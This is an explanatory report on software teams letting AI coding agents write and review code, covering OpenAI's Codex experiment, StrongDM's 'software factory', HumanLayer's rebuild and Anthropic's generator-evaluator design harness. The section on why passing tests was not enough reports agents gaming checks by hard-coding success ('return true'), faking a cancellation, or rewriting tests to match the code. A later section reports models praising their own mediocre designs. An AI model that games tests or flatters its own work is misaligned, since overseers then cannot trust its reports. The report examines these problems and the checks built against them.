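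The team's accounts suggest roughly this division of decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to build next | People |
| What user feedback requires of the product | People, who turn it into acceptance criteria |
| Whether the outcome is right | People |
| Whether a version goes out to users | People, after a smoke test |
| How a completely new screen should work | People, steering Codex closely |
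| How to write the code, tests and documentation | Codex |
| Whether a change is good enough to merge | Mostly Codex and the reviewing agents |
| Which improvements to suggest along the way | Codex, though people can evaluate and schedule them |

Most of the product-design judgement is in the upper half of the table. The experiment is strong evidence that people can stop writing code, and even stop reading most of it before it is merged. It provides much less evidence about letting agents decide what to build or how it should feel to use.

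### What the team has said since

Lopopolo wrote that other teams should not expect the same results from their agents without a similar investment, "at least, not yet". He also did not know whether a codebase written entirely by agents would stay coherent over years, or where human judgement adds the most. In the Latent Space interview, he stressed that the team had started from scratch and so avoided the inconsistencies of an older codebase. Böckeler thinks adding such controls to older software may often not be worth the effort.

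His colleague Alex Kotliarskyi later ran a test that supports the first caveat. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, he describes letting agents work on a simple to-do app without the usual preparation. One agent kept requesting new features and others built them. The agents constantly broke each other's work, and he calls the result "total chaos".

Human attention soon became the limit again. In December 2025, each engineer was merging about three and a half changes a day. After a new model arrived in January, this rose to between five and ten, and switching between tasks left Lopopolo worn out by the end of the day. Kotliarskyi built Symphony, a system that watches a task board and assigns an agent to each open task that is ready to start. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that the number of merged changes, another measure of volume,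 rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks.

Symphony also lets the product manager and the designer describe a feature on the task board and get back a package that includes a video of it running in the real product. This is a large gain for people who used to wait for an engineer. However, the video shows only the route the agent took through the feature, and a new user may well take a different one.

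The trade-off was that engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through a task. Some results "completely missed the mark", and the team used these failures to improve its rules and tools. Kotliarskyi and colleagues still have engineers work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgement, which they say are usually the ones their engineers enjoy most.

Lopopolo has also become wary of approving plans in advance, an option in Claude Code. He mostly skips plans because he knows he would not read them. He warned in his talk that approving an unread plan can commit the agent to instructions nobody wanted. If a team uses plans, he recommends that a person read every line before the agent begins.

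## Software factories in which no person reads the code

StrongDM's AI team forbids people to write or review code, whereas OpenAI's team made human review optional. StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recounts how he and two colleagues set up the team in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. They call the result a software factory. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes visiting them that October and writes that security software is the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

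Another name for this arrangement is a dark factory, after factories run by robots, which can work with the lights off. The name comes from Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which he modelled on the levels of automation in driving. Willison, in *The Five Levels*, summarises the scale, which has six levels because it starts at zero:

- Level 0: the model completes code as the programmer types, or the programmer copies snippets from a chatbot.
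- Level 1: the model writes unimportant pieces, and a person checks all of them.
- Level 2: the person and the model program together, and the person still reads every line.
- Level 3: the model writes most of the code, and the person becomes a full-time reviewer.
- Level 4: the person acts as a manager who works on specifications and plans, and agents do the rest.
- Level 5: the dark factory.

StrongDM is at level 5, and OpenAI's team was probably between levels 4 and 5. The scale mostly measures how much code people write and read. It is a poor guide to who decides what a product is for, and at StrongDM people still decide that.

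### Why passing tests was not enough

The team made little progress until it gave its agents tests to pass, but the agents then took shortcuts. McCarthy's example is the code "return true", which reports success whatever happens. On the gym's cancellation page, a test might press the button and check that the program responds with "cancelled". An agent could pass this test by making the program always respond with "cancelled", without stopping the monthly charge. If the test is in the same codebase as the program, an agent can also rewrite the test to match the code.

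McCarthy's team turned to scenarios, which describe something a user tries to do from start to finish. A gym member might join on the 3rd, cancel on the 10th and look for a charge on next month's bank statement. The button that always answers "cancelled" would fail this scenario. The team often stores its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. Machine-learning researchers likewise hold back some data from training to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or memorised the answers. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside team trying hard to break the product, which is effective but expensive when people do it.

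Hiding the scenarios may not work indefinitely. If agents keep revising the software until the hidden scenarios pass, each result reveals a little about what those scenarios contain, and the software could end up working only for those cases. McCarthy doesn't explain how much his agents learn about a failed run.

People at StrongDM define what the system should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write, test and revise the code until the results settle, without anyone stepping in. Models also simulate users and evaluate the runs.

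The team has to test its product with the services whose permissions the product manages, but the real services limit how often a program can call them. The team therefore had agents build working imitations of six services: Okta (which handles employees' logins), the task tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build the imitation from that. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make each one fully compatible with the most popular public software for connecting to the real service. In the imitation Slack, simulated new employees introduce themselves and then need access to other simulated systems. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

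A clone can be wrong, though. If the real Okta does something its documentation leaves out, the product could pass every scenario and still fail with its first customer. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison calculates this as $20,000 a month per engineer and would find the method far less interesting at that price.

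StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of an AI model, which are numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. The team judges the code only by how it behaves. This is a reasonable way to check a cancellation page, since members use the page without reading its code. But it misses anything that doesn't show up when the code runs, such as how hard the code will be to change next year.

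### What a satisfaction score can hide

Much of the software StrongDM builds contains AI models, so the same request can produce different results each time, and a simple pass or fail doesn't suit it. The team instead measures "satisfaction" by estimating what share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, would probably satisfy the user.

Suppose the gym has 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. The judge accepts 940 of the 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 94%. If the 60 failures are spread evenly across the scenarios, each scenario fails slightly more than once in 20 attempts, and a member who runs into trouble will probably succeed on the second try. But satisfaction is also 94% if three scenarios fail all 20 times and the rest always pass. Perhaps nobody can cancel with a screen reader, while a membership is paused, or after the card on file has expired, however often they try.

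StrongDM can presumably look at each scenario separately, which would expose the three broken ones. The total also gives every scenario the same weight, however many people it affects. If those three situations account for a fifth of real cancellations, a fifth of the members who try to cancel will fail. And the gym can raise satisfaction to 97% (1,940 of 2,000 runs) without repairing anything, by adding 50 easy scenarios that always work.

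Somebody therefore has to choose the scenarios, and that choice determines much of what the product has to be good at. McCarthy's account includes a picture of an interface for "synthetic scenario curation and shaping", which suggests that at StrongDM models draft at least some scenarios and people select and adjust them. A person who picks from a model's list could easily overlook a situation that the model left out.

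Someone also has to decide who "the user" is. An employee who asks for the payroll folder and gets it at once is satisfied, but the company that bought the access software may be alarmed. A similar conflict arises when a gym wants to keep members who want to cancel. The scenario "A member opens the cancellation page, sees a half-price offer and stays" suits the gym, but a page that pesters people could score well on it.

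### Four months of unread code

HumanLayer, a startup that made tools for teams working with coding agents, also stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. In the conference talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, co-founder Dexter Horthy (2026) recalls that the agents eventually hit a problem they couldn't solve, however carefully the team prompted them. He had to dig through code he had stopped reading three months earlier, while the site was down and users were angry.

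The experiment lasted about four months. Dexter Horthy says in a Heavybit podcast interview, *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, that HumanLayer threw out its open-source code in November and December and rebuilt it from scratch because fixing everything wrong with it would have been harder.

Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model gets a real bug from an existing project and tries to fix it many times. The developers then run tests that the model has not seen and reward the attempts that pass. They do not penalise a fix that makes the next change harder, because the difficulty may not appear for months. Horthy concludes that models tend to make a codebase worse over time unless people steer them, and that a better harness can't fully make up for this.

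If he's right, StrongDM's scenarios have a similar weakness, since they also reward code for how it behaves today. Satisfaction could stay at 94% for months while the code became harder to change. This would matter for design too, because a team that can't safely change its code can't easily act on what it learns from users.

Horthy admitted in the talk that he could not prove his general claim, because there were no good benchmarks for whether a model keeps a codebase in good condition. His evidence comes from one company using the models of 2025. He doesn't mention hidden scenarios or cloned services at HumanLayer, so HumanLayer's failure isn't a test of StrongDM's method. He was also selling a workspace where people review agents' plans and code. AI Engineer's profile *Dex Horthy* notes that he was still sceptical in August 2026. He joined Factory, which sells tools for building software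 factories, when it bought HumanLayer in November.

Other evidence supports the narrower point that code can pass its tests and still not be good enough. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, judged AI-written solutions to a standard set of programming problems. After METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, they accepted about 24 percentage points fewer solutions than the automated grader did. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that projects had merged.

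Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark of 150 tasks, built with more than 20 maintainers. A solution fails if it has any flaw that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. Models are improving at this kind of test, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark's second version. Horthy doubts that models can judge quality well enough to solve the problem, because a model that knew what good code looked like would probably have written it already. This argument seems weak to the extent that models resemble people, who often recognise good work they could not have produced.

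### What other factories have produced

StrongDM's own results are the most favourable. Within three months, and before the more reliable models of November 2025 came out, its three engineers had working demonstrations of their agent harness, the cloned services and a swarm of simulated testers. They have since published a system of about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversation histories. They also released their coding agent, Attractor, as three detailed specification files with no code. Users are supposed to have their own agents write the code.

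Attractor suggests a possible answer to Horthy. If the specification is what lasts and agents can rebuild the rest in days, a team might not mind when its code becomes unmanageable. HumanLayer did rebuild, but its users had already been through the outage, and a rebuilt product may lose small behaviours that users depended on and nobody wrote down. McCarthy reports no satisfaction score for a finished product and no count of faults after release, so outsiders can't tell how well the factory's software works for customers.

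Armin Ronacher, an experienced programmer, tried a much looser version. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how he let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a factory over a weekend in September to try to add two features to the programming language Python. The model managed the whole workflow and started its own subagents. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". Its task names had grown from "1, 2, 3" to "8b2c2b3", and its code had become harder to read. This was one weekend with a very ambitious goal and "zero oversight", so it mainly shows that a strong model can't replace the surrounding checks.

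Few companies have publicly adopted the practice of having no person read the code, and PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* names only StrongDM. At PostHog, which sells tools for analysing how people use a product, agents write about 70% of proposed code changes, and people at least skim 80% of those.

*Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) presents broader data, which the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Heavy use of AI was associated with 31% more changes skipping review, 58% more incidents a month and 243% more incidents per change. Together, the last two figures would imply that teams made fewer than half as many changes as before, yet Faros reports that output rose. It may have averaged the figures in different ways. The data don't isolate dark factories, and they are correlations, so they can't show that unread code caused the incidents.

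### How much autonomy the checks can support

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) draws on Horthy's experience to argue that agents should have only as much autonomy as people can verify reliably and with little effort. A task can run unattended if its check is easy to run, fast and hard to fool. At HumanLayer, for example, an agent fixes one kind of flaw each night and proposes a single change, short enough for somebody to read in the morning. People should stay involved where a mistake would do serious damage and only a person would catch it, such as in logins and billing. He thinks the hard part is sorting tasks into these two groups, because reviewing everything creates a bottleneck.

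Osmani's rule resembles the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to delegate only tasks that have a precise check, but he accepts a reviewing agent with "a real rubric" as a check. If a rubric can capture good design, his rule would permit much more delegation of design than it first appears to.

Osmani would also have people apply their judgement to the product, design and architecture before an agent starts work. An hour spent on this lets the reviewer read a 200-line plan instead of searching 2,000 lines of finished code for the agent's decisions. People would still read some code, but less of it, and with a better idea of what to look for.

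Horthy now works in much this order. His team first agrees on the problem, looks at mock-ups and tries to name a measure of whether the feature worked. It then decides how the systems fit together and how to lay out the program. The team gives small changes straight to the agent. To decide how much attention something needs, Horthy weighs how likely the model is to get it wrong against how painful the mistake would be. He is happy to fix a button's colour afterwards. By the same reasoning, the gym's pre-ticked pause belongs in the early discussion, even though it takes no more code than changing a colour.

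Planning first works best when people already know what they want. Lopopolo often discovered what his instructions were missing only while watching Codex work, and that can't happen in a factory nobody watches. PostHog raises the related objection that most factories separate deciding what to build from building it, so the agent receives a ticket without information about who the customers are or what they complain about. It would give agents that information directly so they can make better design decisions. PostHog sells such information, but the point is reasonable, since human designers also do better when they know their users.

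Separate Concerns' *We never needed software factories* (2026) rejects the comparison with a factory because factories produce identical items, while copying software costs almost nothing. It argues for tools that let people and agents work on the same thing at the same time. Programmers have tried working together like this before, but it was usually inefficient because writing the code took so long. Agents now write it much faster. This way of working seems to suit design, because people could react to a screen as it takes shape.

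Osmani's own practice allows both approaches. Osmani's *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (2026) is a guide to building a factory "that still has an owner". It lists four ways a person can take part: shaping the work, steering it, handing it off and approving it.

### Who answers for the result

Osmani also wants engineers to bear the consequences when something goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* doubts that this is possible in a factory like StrongDM's. A person who tests someone else's code brings different assumptions and notices things the programmer missed. If the same kind of model builds and inspects the product, it may miss the same fault both times. More scenarios can't fully solve this, because the same judge assesses all of them.

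It's a fair worry, though nobody has shown how large the overlap is at StrongDM. The team could measure it by planting known faults and comparing which ones the judge misses with which ones people miss. Building with one company's model and judging with another's might reduce it. The article also overstates its case when it claims that no human wrote the test, since it explains earlier that people at StrongDM curate the scenarios. Its argument about the code is stronger. Existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work, and that assumption would be wrong if an access system failed because of an error in a module that no person had ever seen.

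The article identifies three gaps: it's unclear who is liable, customers can't evaluate what the company discloses, and contracts still use disclaimers written for software made by people. It suggests that a confident vendor might offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction score. The gym's 94% shows why customers should be careful of this. A promise about named scenarios, such as "a member using a screen reader can cancel", would be much more useful than one about the total score.

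The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) closes part of the first gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers don't supply it commercially. A manufacturer is liable for the damage a defect causes even if nobody was careless. An injured person therefore doesn't have to find out who should have read the code, and the company can't avoid liability by pointing out that an agent wrote it. A disclaimer can't remove this liability towards the injured person either.

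A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but this will probably be harder if none of its employees understands the code.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work, and only individuals can claim, so a business whose access software failed would mostly have to rely on its contract. The directive also doesn't cover a privacy breach alone or a purely financial loss. The gym member who paid for two months she didn't want would therefore need some other law, such as New York's cancellation rule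 if she lives there.

The directive makes a company liable for a defect regardless of who made the decision behind it. Companies are already liable for many choices their directors never saw. If responsibility means paying for harm, it is not a reason to have a person rather than an AI agent choose the default on a cancellation page, as long as whoever is liable can pay.

Besides money, people who have been harmed usually want to know what happened and want it not to happen again. HumanLayer struggled both to find out what had happened and to prevent a repeat, because nobody knew the code. Many design choices are easier to correct, since anyone can open the page, see the ticked box and untick it. The manager may never learn why the agent ticked it, but the decision becomes hers once she knows about the box and leaves it ticked.

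Responsibility therefore seems to require someone who can find out what the product does, has the authority to change it and faces consequences if it does harm, but that person need not have made each choice. This fits Tomašev and colleagues' warning about people who are there only to take the blame. A manager who signs off a product she has no time to inspect would meet only the last of the three conditions.

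Holding people accountable for a design choice afterwards works only if somebody complains. If a gym's cancellation form has a pre-ticked box that pauses the membership instead of ending it, a member who loses $40 may not notice, or may decide that getting the money back isn't worth an afternoon. Nobody at the gym then has to explain the box, and it stays ticked. A person needs to make choices like this in advance, perhaps by writing a scenario in which a member cancels without changing any boxes and her membership still ends.

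## Anthropic's experiment with an automated design critic

A scenario can show whether a gym member manages to cancel, but not whether the page looks good. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026), of Anthropic's Labs team, describes spending several months trying to get a model to judge appearance too. He wanted Claude to design better web pages and build complete applications without human help.

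He and his colleagues had already tried giving Claude better instructions. Without them, according to Anthropic (2025), a model tends to produce pages with the Inter typeface, purple gradients on a white background and hardly any animation. It falls back on these safe choices because they dominate the web pages that models learn from. The instructions helped a good deal, but then the improvement stopped.

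### Models praise their own designs

When Rajasekaran asked agents to evaluate their own work, they praised it confidently even when a person could see at once that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can show that a layout is dull the way a click can show that a button is broken. This is an engineer's observation, and he gives no figures for how often it happened.

His solution was to divide the work between two agents. A generator builds the page, and an evaluator scores and criticises it. He took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, for example, while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Rajasekaran's loop doesn't train the model, so only the page and the critique change from round to round.

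A separate evaluator is still a language model, and tends to be generous towards the output of language models. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same experiment, his colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say this is because criticising is easier than building. This contradicts Horthy's view of models and code.

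The team also tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning, but decided against it because the generator's misplaced confidence could carry over. The evaluator should instead look only at the page and report what is wrong with it. This removes one way for the two agents to share a mistake, but two copies of the same model may still overlook the same fault, which was Stanford Law School's concern.

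### Four scores for a web page

"Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so Rajasekaran wrote down principles and had the evaluator check whether a page followed them. His rubric has four criteria:

- Design quality: do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own?
- Originality: would a human designer recognise deliberate choices? Unmodified stock components fail, as do purple gradients over white cards.
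- Craft: are the basics right, such as consistent spacing, readable contrast and a clear order of text sizes?
- Functionality: can people understand the interface, find the main actions and finish a task without guessing?

He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality, whereas its designs were often "bland at best". He wanted to push it to take more risks.

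Rajasekaran doesn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how they can change the result. Suppose the evaluator scores two versions of the gym's cancellation page out of ten. The plain version gets 5 for design quality, 5 for originality, 9 for craft and 9 for functionality. The striking version gets 9, 9, 6 and 3. With equal weights, the plain page wins by 7.0 to 6.75. If design quality and originality count for 35% each and the other two for 15% each, the striking page wins by 7.65 to 6.2, although members would struggle to use it. When he moved on to complete applications, he set a minimum for every criterion, so that a high score on one could no longer make up for a failure on another.

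None of the four criteria concerns whose interests a design serves. An attractive page that pauses memberships by default could score well on all of them.

Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator by putting examples in its prompt, each with a detailed score breakdown. This brought its judgements closer to his own and made them drift less between rounds. Prabaker and Wilson add that the team used reference websites to convey its taste, including what should count against a design. They hope such examples teach a distinction between strong and generic design that carries over to other projects. The scores themselves don't carry over well, and Prabaker uses them mainly to follow progress within a single product.

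### The Dutch museum

In each round, the evaluator opened the live page through Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser. It moved around the page, took screenshots, scored the design on the four criteria and wrote a critique. If the scores were rising, the generator refined the design. Otherwise, it dropped the design and tried a completely different style. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page, which took up to four hours.

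Rajasekaran's most striking example is a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a clean, dark landing page that was polished but roughly what he had expected. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling. He had never seen a model make such a leap in a single attempt.

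The room is certainly more original than the ninth version, but it may not be a better museum website, since somebody who only wants the opening hours might prefer the earlier design. The museum is fictional, so it has no real visitors who could compare the two.

Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, while the designs grew more complex. Later versions tended to be better overall, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. He doesn't say whether the evaluator had also scored those middle versions higher. If it had, a program could keep the highest-scoring version. Otherwise, the evaluator's judgement differed from his despite the calibration, and a person would have to look through the versions and choose. The loop does leave several versions to choose from, which web-building tools usually don't.

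The wording of the criteria also affected the designs in ways he had not foreseen. When he included a phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality", the pages began to look alike. This happened because the generator was also given the criteria and used them as instructions. Even its first attempts, before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria.

Some of the improvement therefore came from the text of the rubric alone, though Rajasekaran doesn't measure how much. Anyone can get that part by pasting good criteria into a prompt, without paying for hours of criticism. If thousands of people paste in the same criteria, their pages may end up looking alike.

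### From one sentence to sixteen features

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, the planner, which turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. He told it to set an ambitious scope and leave the technical details open, because an early technical mistake would affect everything built on it. The generator then worked in sprints, building one feature at a time, and the evaluator tested each sprint by clicking through the running application as a user would. All three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

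Rajasekaran asked for a tool for making retro video games. His one sentence named four parts: a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), a way to define how these behave, and a mode for playing the result. The planner returned a specification of 16 features in ten sprints. Rajasekaran reproduces the beginning of it in an appendix, and together with the finished application it shows how many product decisions no person made:

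- The product is called RetroForge.
- It is for anyone from hobbyists to independent developers, who can make games without writing traditional code.
- It opens on a dashboard, where each project has a card with its name, a thumbnail and the date of the last change.
- Users can duplicate a project, and they have to confirm before they delete one.
- Games come in fixed screen sizes, such as 256 by 224 pixels, and consist of tiles 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide.
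- The sprite editor offers a palette of 54 colours.
- The product includes animation, sound effects, music, ready-made behaviours and links for sharing finished games.
- The whole application follows one visual style, which the planner devised after reading Anthropic's design instructions.

Many of these choices are sensible. A careful designer would add the confirmation before deleting, and two of the suggested sizes, 256 by 224 and 160 by 144, were the resolutions of the Super Nintendo and the Game Boy. The specification also explains each feature through user stories, short statements that begin "As a user, I want to". Product managers normally write these after talking to users, but the planner had no users to talk to, so it wrote what they would plausibly want.

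One decision did come from a person. Rajasekaran had told the planner to look for places to add AI features to any product, so RetroForge has a built-in Claude assistant that can draw sprites and lay out levels. He found that the assistant sped up his work considerably, but the same instruction would have applied to a product whose users had no need for AI features.

The planner described features only broadly, so the generator and the evaluator negotiated a "sprint contract" before each sprint. The generator proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator objected to weak tests, excessive scope and missing cases until they agreed. The contract for the level editor contained 27 criteria. The two agents decided between themselves what counted as finished, whereas in OpenAI's experiment people turned users' needs into acceptance criteria.

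### What the extra money bought

Rajasekaran gave the same sentence to a single agent running the same model. He compared the two results by using them:

| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Layout | Most of the window stayed empty | The drawing area filled the window |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but ignored the keyboard | Characters moved, with some faults in the physics |
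| Guidance to create sprites before a level | None | None |

The single agent's version looked fine when Rajasekaran opened it. According to Prabaker and Wilson, it displayed a score and a health bar, but pressing the arrow keys did nothing. The code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this. Anyone would consider a game maker that can't run games a failure, so this part of the comparison hardly depends on his taste.

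The comparison is still loose. He reports one run of each kind, and the larger system differed in several ways at once, so it's unclear how much the planner and the evaluator each contributed. The larger system also cost 22 times as much. For the same $200, he could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, and perhaps one of those versions would have worked.

The evaluator found real faults. One tool was supposed to fill a rectangle with tiles but placed them only where the user began and stopped dragging. The delete key did not remove a selected character. The evaluator traced this second fault to a line of code that checked for two selections when a click made only one. That diagnosis was specific enough for the generator to repair the fault straight away.

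Getting the evaluator to this point took a lot of human work, which is not included in the $200. Early versions found real problems, decided they were not a big deal and approved the work. They also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for places where the evaluator's judgement differed from his, and changed its instructions. He did this several times before he found its grading reasonable.

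### The missing hint

Even then, the finished application had small layout flaws and undiscovered bugs in features the evaluator had not tried thoroughly. In one level the built-in assistant had made, a wall was too high to jump over, so Rajasekaran got stuck.

The most telling failure was that nothing in the interface made clear that users had to create sprites and characters before they could put anything in a level. Rajasekaran discovered this by exploring the interface. The single agent's version had the same problem, so an extra $191 and more than five hours of planning and criticism had not fixed it.

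His own functionality criterion for web pages is that people can complete tasks without guessing, and he had to guess. The most likely explanation is that the evaluator checked the application against a contract whose items each described something a tool should do, and every tool can pass even if a newcomer has no idea which to open first. The evaluator also received the original specification repeatedly during the build, as Prabaker and Wilson explain, so it never saw the application as a first-time user would.

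Rajasekaran attributes the failure to a gap in the model's "product intuition" and thinks that more rounds aimed at this kind of problem could help. That is plausible, since the contract could now require that a first-time user be able to get from an empty project to a playable level without instructions. But a person had to get lost before the need for that requirement was clear. An hour with two people who had never seen RetroForge would probably have revealed the same problem for far less than $200.

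### Less scaffolding and a music program

Each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and Rajasekaran wanted to know which assumptions still held. He first cut the system back drastically, but he could not match the earlier results or tell which missing part had made the difference. He then removed one component at a time. By then, he also had Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

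The new model could build for over two hours without losing track, so Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after each full build. He kept the planner because, without it, the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. He counts having fewer features as a fault, but it may not always be one, since users have to learn each additional feature. Neither he nor the planner had any evidence that people wanted all sixteen features in the game maker.

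He tested the simpler system with a one-line request for a full music production program that runs in a browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The three rounds of building cost about $114, and the three rounds of evaluation cost just over $10. The planner, which decided what the product would be, ran for less than five minutes and cost 46 cents.

The criticism therefore cost little, and most of the expense came from the repairs that followed, at about $43. After the first round, the evaluator praised the program's look but failed it because several central features were display-only. For example, users could see audio clips on the timeline but couldn't drag them. After the second round, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything. A person glancing at the screen before approving it would easily miss these faults.

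Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Nearly all of the build was close to that limit for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the build alone, and the evaluator was a needless expense for those parts, though it still helped with the harder ones.

The evaluator was also limited to judging what it could perceive. The agents could set a tempo, write a melody and add drums, but Claude can't hear, so they couldn't tell whether the result was pleasant. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

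### One person's taste

The experiment shows that written criteria can improve how a model's designs look, at least to the person who wrote them. Rajasekaran chose the principles and the scored examples and corrected the evaluator when it disagreed with him, so the system ought to produce pages he likes. He also judged the results himself, knowing which system had made each application he compared, and he reports no ratings from other designers or users.

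This is still more than OpenAI's linters could do for the look of a screen. It suggests that people can put a useful part of their taste into words and examples, and that a model can then apply it for hours without them. It can't show that the taste is good, or that anyone else shares it. (Other researchers have measured how often models and designers agree.)

If the gym manager typed one sentence into this system, the rubric would reward the boldness that Rajasekaran wanted from Claude, and no agent would ask whether that suited her taste. Tomašev and colleagues want people to give repeated feedback in matters of taste. Prabaker and Wilson describe an easy way to add it, in which the loop stops at a chosen point, a person writes a comment, and the agents carry on. They would eventually like to build recurring comments into the harness so that people need not repeat them. That makes sense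 for a manager who always wants larger text, but it makes less sense for one who changes her mind when she sees the page.

Wilson also thinks the complete system mainly suits new projects. An existing product has its own conventions, so its evaluator would need a rubric that reflects them. Prabaker names no production tool inside Anthropic that the system built from start to finish, though teams there have reused the separation of builder and critic for tasks such as fixing bugs.

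### What newer models do without it

Both models Rajasekaran used are now several releases old. Anthropic's current models date from 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Parts of his harness were already out of date when he wrote about it. An earlier version restarted the agent with a fresh memory at intervals, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the limit of its context window. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the case to argue that developers should keep questioning what they have built around a model.

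He has not published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model, so there is only indirect evidence of how much of the rest is still necessary. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, whereas earlier models needed a complex harness to finish one. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can create a website and check that its features work. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as crediting Fable with judgement and taste that earlier models lacked, though Cherny works for the company that sells it. The same post passes on advice to consider removing old instructions for Fable 5 but to keep giving it criteria for checking its results. Following that advice would mean keeping the rubric even if much of the system around it were removed.

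An independent newsletter review from September 2026, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, is more reserved. It reports that GPT-6 Astra produced designs the reviewers wanted to keep, but tended to add text and interface elements the task didn't need. Deciding what to leave out is also part of product-design judgement, and a planner told to be ambitious would do little to help with it.

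At least one product still includes a separate critic. According to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, which draws on a session recorded in April 2026, Anthropic's design tool consisted of Claude Opus 4.7, a very long prompt, 55 tools and a second agent for checking the work.

Recent models also fall short on ordinary professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) describes a second test, from a few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Both results cover Epoch's tasks as a whole, so they don't show how well the models did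 on design alone.

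## How well automated judges match designers

Rajasekaran corrected his evaluator until its scores came close to his own. A company that wants a model to stand in for the designer who reviews its screens also needs to know whether other designers would agree with it, and how often designers agree with one another. Researchers have compared automated judges (models that score or criticise work) with expert opinions, user ratings, and what people or software did on the page. A judge that does well on one of these comparisons can do badly on another.

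### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the gym manager shows two designers 100 pairs of draft cancellation pages, and each designer picks the better page in every pair. If they pick the same page 62 times, their pairwise agreement is 62%, only about 12 percentage points higher than if they had both tossed coins.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

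kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. If the two designers check 100 finished pages for errors and each passes 90 of them, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

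### Twenty designers and the same 600 pairs

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much professional designers agree about mobile screens designed by AI models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce versions of screens from 100 descriptions, then formed 600 pairs, each showing two versions of the same screen. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged every pair, for a total of 12,000 comparisons.

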